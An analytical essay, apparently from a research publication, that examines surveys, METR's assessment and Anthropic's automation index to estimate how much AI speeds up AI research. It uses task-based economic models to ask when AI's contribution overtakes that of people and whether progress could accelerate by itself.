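By then many developers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR therefore thought its estimates of the speed-up were probably too low. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI makes half of them three times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. She would be 1.5 times as fast overall with AI. If she submits only the tasks where AI doesn't help, the trial will show no speed-up.

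Agents also make the speedup harder to measure, because a developer can start several at once and do something else while they run. The hours she spends on one task then no longer reflect how much she gets done.

A trial could get around people's reluctance to work without AI by comparing a newer model with an older one. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial of this kind. It would show how much each new model adds, though not the total uplift from AI. The gain from each new model matters more for judging whether AI progress is accelerating itself.

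### What researchers report

Most estimates come from surveys of staff because there are no recent trials at AI companies. Technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about four times. gentic.news describes this as the median answer in a March 2026 poll that asked 130 research staff to estimate their output with the model.

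By the autumn, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, so it isn't directly comparable with the March poll.

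These numbers are hard to interpret. Someone who has used AI every day for a year has to imagine how the same work would go without it. People may also have different measures in mind, such as how fast code gets written or how much the week's work is worth. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

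Self-reports may still be useful for judging whether AI's effect on research speed is growing. If the same people overestimate by a similar amount each time, a rise in their answers reflects a real gain even though each answer is too high. The rise at Anthropic is also large enough that a change in mood seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The next table takes the reported figures at face value and assumes that labour was a third of research cost. The middle column keeps that share constant. The last column treats labour and chips as strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

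| Reported productivity | Research effort, constant share | Research effort, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 2.29 | 1.44 |

In the middle column, even a twelvefold productivity gain for every researcher would raise research effort only 2.3-fold. In the last column, effort can never rise more than 1.5-fold, however productive researchers become. If AI has doubled the pace of progress at a company, either chips must limit research less than the last column implies, or AI must also have improved how the company uses its chips.

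### Counting code and releases

Companies can count what their engineers produce instead of relying on opinions. In the best-known example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's average engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

In March, the median Anthropic researcher reported a gain of about four times, so staff evidently don't equate eight times as many lines of code with eight times as much work. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same purpose, and it makes small tools and one-off experiments easy enough to be worth writing. Line counts also don't show whether the code was needed.

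More code can also move the delay to another step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The software firm that He and colleagues studied had the same problem.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied whether AI's effect on coding activity carried through to finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The additional releases may therefore be worth less than earlier ones, though new software also needs time to find users.

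AI research could differ from the software market in this respect, because an AI company uses its own training code and doesn't have to persuade anyone to download an improvement. But it still has to test the improvement, and a merged change may add nothing to the next model.

Spending on AI labour is another possible indicator. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research, since a company would be unlikely to spend compute on agents that didn't help. But the increase doesn't show how large the contribution is without the starting share, because growth from 0.01% to 1% and growth from 0.5% to 50% are both 100-fold.

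### What it means for Claude to lead the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal records of its work, including Slack messages, and rated the work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop.

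AL3 and AL4 matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. To reach AL5, it would have to identify a problem, decide what work is needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. In August it led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

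The 26% figure depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose AI leads 26 of a company's 100 tasks, but each of those would take a person one hour and each of the other 74 would take ten. AI would then lead 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the work measured in human hours. The share could also rise because people now give agents many small jobs that nobody used to do.

The records may also be biased towards AI, because agents leave a written trace of nearly everything they do, while a researcher's decision to abandon a project may go unrecorded. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If a newer model gives higher ratings than an older one, the index will rise even if the work stays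 the same.

A steep rise can also come from tasks changing category. If an agent used to need a prompt for every stage of a task and now needs only one at the start, the whole task moves from "collaborates" to "leads", even though the person may save only a few minutes.

For these reasons the index can't be read as a speed-up, but a hypothetical calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose AI saves 90% of the human time on the work it leads and 50% on the roughly 64% of work where it collaborates. People could then do the same work in about 45% of the time, making them 2.2 times as productive. If collaboration saves only 20% of the time, they would be 1.6 times as productive. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps with the work it doesn't lead, which the index doesn't measure.

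If labour is a third of the cost, those gains would raise research effort by only 31% and 16%. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of the work without having doubled the pace of progress.

### Whether the pace has doubled

Anthropic has been testing for such a doubling. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. That version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

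In September Anthropic had still not found a sustained doubling of research speed attributable to AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough outside estimate. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

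METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Successive models' scores have been rising faster since October 2025, but how much faster depends on the analysis, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
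| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. According to thezvi, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. One could still argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

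Even if the pace has doubled, AI may not be the only cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration.

If the pace is now 2 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times, and AI multiplied that by about 1.67. This factor is close to the estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card and below Anthropic's threshold of 2, even though the overall pace has doubled. If the pace is instead 1.3 or 3 times the old one, the same 80% share gives an AI factor of 1.2 or 2.1, so METR's numbers are not enough to tell whether AI alone has doubled the pace.

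In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that by her reading the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy had been crossed. Estimates of the speedup are now so close to a factor of two that the choice of baseline can affect whether the threshold counts as crossed.

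The automation index and the measured pace may also differ because of timing. The index for August describes work that people and agents did that month, but some of that work goes into models that finish training later, so it affects benchmark scores with a delay. If Claude's share of the work was really below 1% in February, Claude-led work contributed little to the models that appeared in the spring.

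The acceleration so far seems to have come mostly from AI assisting people rather than from agents working independently. Staff told METR this, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. An index of AI-led work could therefore miss most of today's speed-up.

Benchmark scores are also a limited measure of progress because they cover well-specified tasks, where agents are strongest and training gives the clearest feedback. A company could double its models' rate of improvement on such tasks while their ability to choose goals improved much more slowly. Anthropic still counted choosing goals among Claude's weaknesses earlier in the year.

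Outsiders also have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment and was free to state its main conclusions, but it says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

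## When AI's contribution overtakes that of people

If Anthropic's staff find it hard to say how much AI speeds up their research, they will also find it hard to say when AI starts to contribute more than they do. Better data would settle only part of the question. The answer also depends on how easily AI and people can replace each other, and on how to divide credit for work they do together.

### How complementarity moves the crossovers

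AI-alone parity and human redundancy can arrive together or far apart, depending on σ. The developer with 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 9,000 illustrates this. Tadepalli considers only values of σ below 1, so the figures for higher values extend his formula and are not his results.

When σ is above 1, research can continue even if nobody does some of the tasks. Without people, the formula for research capacity reduces to

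$$\alpha^{1/(\sigma-1)}X$$

People can do every task, so their capacity without AI is L. Setting the two equal shows that AI reaches parity when the share of tasks it can do is

$$\alpha=\left(\frac{L}{X}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

In the example, L/X is 1/9. The table shows the share of tasks AI must be able to do for each event to occur. People count as redundant once removing them would cut research capacity by less than 25%.

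| σ | AI-alone parity | Human redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 57% |
| 2 | 11% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 91% |
| 1.1 | 80% | 98% |
| 1 or below | 100% | 100% |

Stronger complementarity delays parity in every row. As σ falls from 2, parity also moves closer to redundancy, so the change looks later and more sudden. The gap also narrows as σ rises above about 2, because AI that replaces people very easily makes them redundant sooner. At σ = 1.1, AI alone would match about 9 researchers when it could do half of the tasks, 970 when it could do 80%, and 9,000 when it could do them all. At σ = 1 or below, AI alone would produce nothing until it could do the last task. At that point it would have nine times the capacity of people alone, and people would become redundant.

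At parity with σ = 2, people alone and AI alone each have a capacity of 1,000, but together they reach about 3,800.

A developer can reach parity by buying more AI labour only if σ is above 1. With ten times as much AI labour, the automated share needed for parity would fall from 33% to 11% at σ = 1.5, but would stay at 100% at σ = 1 or below.

Duplicated work makes people redundant sooner but doesn't change when AI reaches parity with them, because it reduces the output of both equally. If progress rises with the square root of capacity, people become redundant at σ = 2 when AI can do 50% of the tasks instead of 82%.

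The formula also gives a rough check on high values of σ. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August. If that were the automated share and σ were 2, AI alone would match people when AI labour outnumbered them by only four to one. This is hard to believe because agents do so badly on whole projects. Either σ is well below 2 or the automated share is much smaller than 26%. A smaller share is plausible because people still supervised the work that Claude led.

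### When AI is bad at a task but can still attempt it

The abrupt change at low σ comes partly from assuming that AI can't do the remaining tasks at all. Suppose instead that AI can attempt them but is only a fraction ε as productive as it is on the tasks it does well. If a developer without people allocates its AI labour well, its capacity is

$$X\left[\alpha+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon^{\sigma-1}\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

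The next table uses Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ. The automated share now means the share of tasks that AI does as well as people do.

| AI's productivity on the remaining tasks | AI-alone parity | Human redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 7% | 95% |
| One hundredth | 73% | 99% |
| One thousandth | 90% | 99% |

Parity now depends heavily on how badly AI does its worst tasks, but redundancy hardly depends on this. In the middle row, the team would still be about eight times as productive as AI alone at parity. So even with strong complementarity, a developer could pass parity well before its people became redundant.

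Cotra puts the two events closer together. On Planned Obsolescence, she says her 25% test identifies AI systems that are "somewhat better than parity". She guesses that AI research will take a couple of years to go from adequacy to parity, but only about one more to reach supremacy, when people would get in the way. By parity, she argues, AI companies would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands. If progress speeds up as much as she expects, the two events could be close in time even if the gap between them is wide when measured in tasks.

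### Dividing the credit

Measuring a contribution by what would be lost without it can count some capacity twice. At parity with σ = 2, removing either the AI or the people would cut capacity by 74%, and the two losses add up to 147%. Of the total capacity of 3,800, people alone and AI alone account for 2,000. The other 1,800 exists only when both are present, so it is included in both losses. If people and AI were perfect substitutes, there would be no shared part, and the losses would add up to exactly 100%.

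One way to avoid double counting is to split the shared credit equally, a rule game theorists call the Shapley value. With two parties, AI then gets more than half of the total credit exactly when AI alone outperforms people alone. But equal splitting is a fairness convention that nothing about research requires.

Economists more often look at an input's marginal contribution, which is how much output would rise with slightly more of that input. In the task model, the percentage gains from 1% more AI labour and from 1% more people add up to 1%, so each can be treated as a share of the credit. The table compares this measure with removal at σ = 0.61, again assuming that AI can't do the remaining tasks. Removing the people would eliminate all output in every row. The last column compares the gain from hiring one more researcher with the same gain at a developer that has no AI.

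| Tasks AI can do | Capacity lost without AI | AI's share by marginal contribution | Value of one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 2% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 76% | 20% | 3.4 |
| 70% | 87% | 50% | 3.8 |
| 80% | 89% | 70% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.0 |

By marginal contribution, AI overtakes people when it can do about 70% of the tasks. By removal, people remain the more important input throughout.

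The two measures can move in opposite directions. If AI can do half of the tasks and the developer gets ten times as much AI labour, the loss from removing the AI rises from 76% to 82%, but AI's marginal share falls from 20% to 5%, so extra AI labour is less useful to the developer than before.

Cost shares are easier to observe. If a researcher costs $1 million a year and the equivalent AI labour costs $20,000, AI accounts for 15% of the developer's spending on research labour in every row of the table. That would be close to AI's marginal share when AI can do half of the tasks, but far below it when AI can do 80%. Cost shares match marginal contributions only once a developer has adjusted its budget to what AI can do, and a shortage of chips could delay that adjustment for years.

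A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, reconstructs his crossover argument as saying that a project grows until it drives most of its own improvement, then improves itself recursively to superintelligence. For that to follow, a better system has to speed up improvement by more than extra outside work would, so the crossover needs the marginal measure. Showing that progress would stop without the system isn't enough, because we can learn little about the effect of adding to an input from the effect of removing it.

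The marginal measure has to count everything a better system adds, but the table counts only extra AI labour. A better model can also do more kinds of task. In the example, raising the automated share from 50% to 60% helps more than having ten times as much AI labour. If improvements to the system regularly let it do more kinds of task like this, Bostrom's crossover comes before the 70% in the table.

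The same commenter complains that the book gives no quantitative sense of where the crossover lies, and doubts that one project would grow large enough to rival the rest of the world in producing what it needs. The commenter points out that interest in a project often increases the effort that goes into it without the project growing to that scale.

### People with AI are a rising baseline

AI-alone parity compares AI with people who have no AI, but the people who actually work on a system have some. When a company releases a new model, its researchers have already been using the previous one. If the older model multiplies their research capacity by u, the new model working alone overtakes them when

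$$\alpha=\left(\frac{uL}{X}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

for σ above 1. At σ = 1.5, the share of tasks that AI must be able to do rises from 33% with no uplift to 47% with a twofold uplift and 67% with a fourfold one. Each improvement in AI moves both sides of the comparison, so the crossover moves up as AI approaches it. The relevant uplift is on research capacity as a whole, which is probably smaller than the productivity gains that staff report.

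If people can use the same AI they are being compared with, AI alone has to match people and AI working together. In the task model it never does, because people always add something. Even when AI can do every task, AI labour in the example has a capacity of 9,000 alone and 10,000 with the researchers. The task model leaves out the coordination costs of real teams, so in practice AI alone could outperform the team.

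Bostrom's crossover also depends on people outside the project, because they count among the "others" who work on a system. Chip designers, rival laboratories and open-source programmers all contribute to a company's models, and they use AI too. Suppose a project contributes a tenth as much to its own improvement as the outside world does, and its contribution triples every year. The project overtakes the outside world in about two years if the outside contribution stays constant, but takes nearly six if that contribution doubles every year.

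A system could therefore become far more capable than all of unaided humanity without reaching Bostrom's crossover, if the rest of the world was also improving quickly. The fixed baseline is better for judging how far AI has come, while the rising baseline is the right one for judging whether one project could get far ahead of the others.

### Gradual progress or surges

How fast AI moves through these stages depends partly on how it improves at individual tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) distinguish two patterns in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a "crashing wave", models go quickly from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they improve steadily on short and long tasks alike.

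The MIT FutureTech team tested this on text-based work from across the US economy. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings to answers by 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of real tasks. They rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

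Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Making a task ten times as long lowered a 60% success rate by about 7 percentage points. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data on software and research tasks in the same way, the slope was four times as steep, implying a drop of about 26 points. They argue that neither errors in the task lengths nor METR's inclusion of very short tasks is likely to explain the whole difference. They think a more likely reason is that METR's tasks have more clearly determined answers.

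The slopes imply very different speeds of change. On the MIT figures, success on a given task would take about 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%. With METR's slope and a time horizon that doubles every 131 days (METR's estimate for the period since 2023), it would take about five years, so even a crashing wave would give some warning. The five-year figure is a rough calculation, but MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) similarly describes METR's surges as lasting "just a few years".

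It isn't clear which pattern applies to AI research. Computing and mathematical jobs in the MIT data had almost the same slope as the rest, so the subject alone doesn't make progress abrupt. But models in the study were given all the information they needed and had to write answers of at most 700 words, without editing files or running experiments. METR's tasks are closer to a research engineer's work. The MIT data also end with models from 2025, before the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

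Mertens and colleagues project that AI will succeed at 88–97% on most of their tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue, a pace they regard as an upper bound. Even if AI improved just as gradually at AI research, its contribution could still overtake people's suddenly. If σ is low and there are some tasks AI can't do at all, the automated share could rise by a few percentage points a year, but AI would be unable to do research alone until it mastered the last task.

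### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight. It recommends using several together because none is reliable on its own. Five are most relevant to whether AI is overtaking people.

| Metric | Possible sign that AI is overtaking people | Why it could mislead |
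|---|---|---|
| Trials of people alone, AI alone and teams | AI alone does best | Results depend on the tasks and on the people's expertise |
| Number of researchers | It falls | Funding and the job market also affect it |
| Use of computing power | More goes to AI working inside the company | More efficient models may need less |
| Computing's share of research spending | It rises | Larger training runs and dearer chips also raise it |
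| Actions AI may take without approval | The list grows | Staff may not follow the formal rules |

Only the trials directly measure how people alone, AI alone and the team perform. Chan and colleagues want companies to fix in advance how people and AI will work together, because this affects what a result means. If people mainly review the AI's work and the team does best, their oversight is still improving the results. The same result would not show whether oversight helps if people and AI mostly worked in parallel.

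Such trials are expensive, though adding a test of AI alone costs little where a human result already exists. They also cover only tasks that fit into a trial, so parity with people on a week-long project would not show that AI could run a laboratory for a year.

Headcount is likely to be a late signal that AI's contribution has overtaken people's. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so companies may keep hiring as long as human labour still limits some part of the work. The task model shows the same pattern in the example at σ = 0.61, where the value of one more researcher peaks at almost four times its original level when AI can do about 65% of the tasks, then returns to that original level at 90%. A company at the peak would want more researchers than ever, even though AI's marginal contribution was about to overtake theirs.

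Computing's share of spending could fall even as AI contributes more. When σ is below 1 and AI labour gets cheaper, a developer buys more of it but spends a smaller share of its budget on it, unless AI also becomes able to do more tasks. A flat or falling share would therefore be weak evidence that automation had stalled.

Chan and colleagues also warn that automating the last research activity that depends on people might accelerate progress dramatically while changing the metrics only slightly. For example, a company could have automated most of its research but still need people to set the overall direction. They add that many of the metrics describe automation that has already happened, so there might be little time to respond to a worrying trend.

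Anthropic has since reported some measures of this kind, including AI's role in development and people's ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the company has not proposed thresholds at which these measures would trigger limits. Choosing a threshold would be difficult because, in the example where AI can attempt every task, parity came anywhere from 7% to 90% automation, depending on how badly AI did its worst tasks. A limit on the automated share alone could therefore come far too early or too late, unless the company also tested how well its agents could do their hardest tasks without people.

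## Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration while people are still needed

Whether AI progress can keep speeding up by itself depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, even though ideas get harder to find. A company could not determine this just by measuring exactly how much AI contributes to its research. Work that still needs people weakens the link between better AI and faster research.

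The original argument for an intelligence explosion, made by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, left people out. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument implicitly relies on each machine designing a better successor.

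The word "unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement could be smaller than the last or take longer to find.

### Starting from full automation

Economists often describe this race between better researchers and harder problems with a formula from a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

$$\dot A=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it improves, R is research effort and δ is a constant. Duplicated work makes λ less than 1. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

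Suppose AI does all the research and A measures its efficiency. Doubling A then lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the formula makes Ȧ proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), so the growth rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β.

The return to research, λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes full automation and puts this return between 1 and 4. Tadepalli lists four other estimates, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Three have ranges extending below 1, so even full automation might not produce self-sustaining acceleration.

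While people are still needed, research effort does not grow in proportion to AI's efficiency. Progress can still accelerate, but that requires more than a return above 1.

### Three responses multiplied together

Cunningham and colleagues follow a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models increase research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

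$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The last factor, ε_{C,A}, measures how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, and the middle factor measures how strongly research effort responds to capability. The need for people mainly affects the middle factor, because a better model raises total effort only a little if it can't help with the steps that limit the pace of research.

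The estimate of the condition uses points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability. Data on training compute and ECI scores suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a response of 6.5. This assumes that better algorithms raise a model's score as much as an equivalent increase in training compute.

They estimate the return to research by comparing how fast efficiency and research inputs have grown. Both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return at 1. The product then exceeds 1 only if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

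A 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort rises by about 1%, just enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next improvement. At 9% per point, effort rises by only about 0.6%, and progress would slow down if staff and chips stopped growing.

The 9% figure comes from a rough calculation about Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI provided no clear uplift at the beginning of that period, and use the fourfold gain that staff later reported for the end. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken nearly a twelvefold gain, because

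$$e^{16/6.5}\approx 11.7$$

They conclude that AI progress at Anthropic was probably not self-sustaining over this period. That seems right, but the figures on both sides are very uncertain. The fourfold gain refers to Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and it measures people's productivity rather than research effort. If labour is a constant third of research cost, a fourfold productivity gain raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per ECI point.

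The average may also understate how strong the response was by the end of the period. If the response started at zero and grew steadily, an average of 9% would imply about 17% by the end. The loop could then have become self-sustaining by that point, even though the average response was too weak to sustain it.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table keeps research inputs growing threefold a year and uses other estimates of that rate of improvement, which Cunningham and colleagues collected.

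| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | First stage of training, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | First stage of training, main estimate | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All of model development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All of model development | 7% |

A 9% response would be enough on the fastest estimate, but even a response four times as strong would fall short on the slowest. Companies could narrow this range by publishing how much compute they have used to train their models since 2024.

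Spending on AI labour provides another estimate of the middle factor. Older evidence on the trade-off between training compute and running costs implies that one ECI point is worth about 15–30% more AI labour. How much this adds to research effort depends on AI labour's share of research spending. If one point is worth 30% more AI labour, that share would have to be about half to reach the 15% threshold. If it is worth 15% more, even spending the whole budget on AI labour would fall slightly short.

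Nobody outside the companies knows that share. The calculation also treats a better model only as more of the same labour, but some of its value comes from doing tasks that earlier models couldn't do.

### Taking over tasks and making AI labour cheaper

Tadepalli treats those two benefits separately. In his model, acceleration lasts only if AI both takes over human tasks and gets cheaper fast enough, and very fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other.

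Tasks that still need people limit how much cheaper AI labour alone can increase research effort. If AI learns new tasks without getting cheaper, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work, and total research effort stops growing. Cheaper AI labour therefore plays the same role as population growth in older growth models, where more people meant more researchers.

His conditions compare growth rates:

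$$\frac{g_\nu}{g_R}>1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}>1$$

Here g_ν is the growth in AI labour supplied per chip, g_α is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, and g_R is the growth of research inputs. The left condition gives the efficiency return, and the right condition gives the capability return.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to infer the share of the work that only humans can do. He assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, then estimates how much of the work is in longer tasks. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the remaining human work. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more training compute.

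The resulting capability return is 3.45 and the efficiency return is 1.07. Doubling cumulative research would therefore raise the limit that human tasks place on research about elevenfold and make AI labour about 2.1 times as efficient. If either gain were less than twofold, it would be too small to sustain the acceleration. On these numbers, the need for people is less of an obstacle than the cost of AI labour.

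This result depends on σ, because the remaining human tasks hold research back less when σ is higher. The next table shows the capability return for different values of σ, using METR's doubling time since 2023 and its slower doubling time for 2019–2025.

| σ | Horizon doubles every 131 days | Horizon doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.61 | 3.45 | 2.3 |
| 0.83 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

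At σ = 0, the capability return stays above 1 on the recent trend but falls below it on the longer one. On the longer trend, the condition holds once σ reaches about 0.1. In this model, strong complementarity alone therefore does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration, provided AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks.

The capability return is less certain than it appears in the table. Tadepalli estimates the amount of long work from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, and none of them takes more than 18.5 hours. When he includes tasks of more than an hour, the estimate implies a capability return of about 1.4 at σ = 0.61 and 0.5 at σ = 0. AI research includes projects that take months, and the data contain no tasks nearly that long.

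Progress on benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on research. According to Naam's figures, the research tasks that OpenAI's models completed reliably in July 2026 were about as long as the average for the first seven months of the year. At σ = 0.61, the capability condition would fail if horizons on research tasks took more than about 450 days to double. Researchers may have been giving the agents harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some progress. Tadepalli's calculation uses no data from inside AI companies, so it can't be used to check this.

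### What the 49% measures

The efficiency return of 1.07 leaves little margin for error. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient, and gives half the weight to the one that measures the cost of running models. The table shows the return each estimate would give by itself.

| Evidence | Yearly efficiency gain | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Running open models to a fixed science score | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
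| Training language models to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The estimate of running costs is the most relevant, because research capacity depends on how many AI researchers a company's chips can run. But it covers a small set of open models from April 2024 to November 2025. The other estimates cover longer periods but measure training costs.

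To allow for this uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but didn't get cheaper fast enough. The reverse happened in 7%, and both conditions failed in the remaining 7%.

The 49% depends on the ranges he chose to cover published estimates, many of which describe AI development before agents did much research, so it is not the probability that AI progress will accelerate by itself. A plausible change to one input can also reverse the central result. Counting experimental compute as a research input raises the growth rate of inputs and lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80.

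The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variation in the outcome, while knowing σ, which measures how easily AI labour replaces people, would remove only 2%. Within this model, researchers would therefore learn more from better data on the cost of AI labour than from a better estimate of σ.

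### Experiments limit people and AI alike

An AI system doing research needs chips to test a new training method, just as a human researcher does. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assume that AI can perfectly substitute for human researchers and examine whether a shortage of compute for experiments could still prevent AI progress from accelerating.

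Their answer depends on how easily research labour, whether human or AI, can replace research compute. This elasticity of substitution is separate from σ. If it is above 1, careful thought can make up for missing experiments, and acceleration requires only λ > β, as in the models that start from full automation. If it is exactly 1, the return to research, λ/β, has to be higher. For example, it would have to exceed 3 if labour contributed a third of research effort.

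If the elasticity is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing because they have too few chips. Progress could then accelerate on its own only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce the same acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

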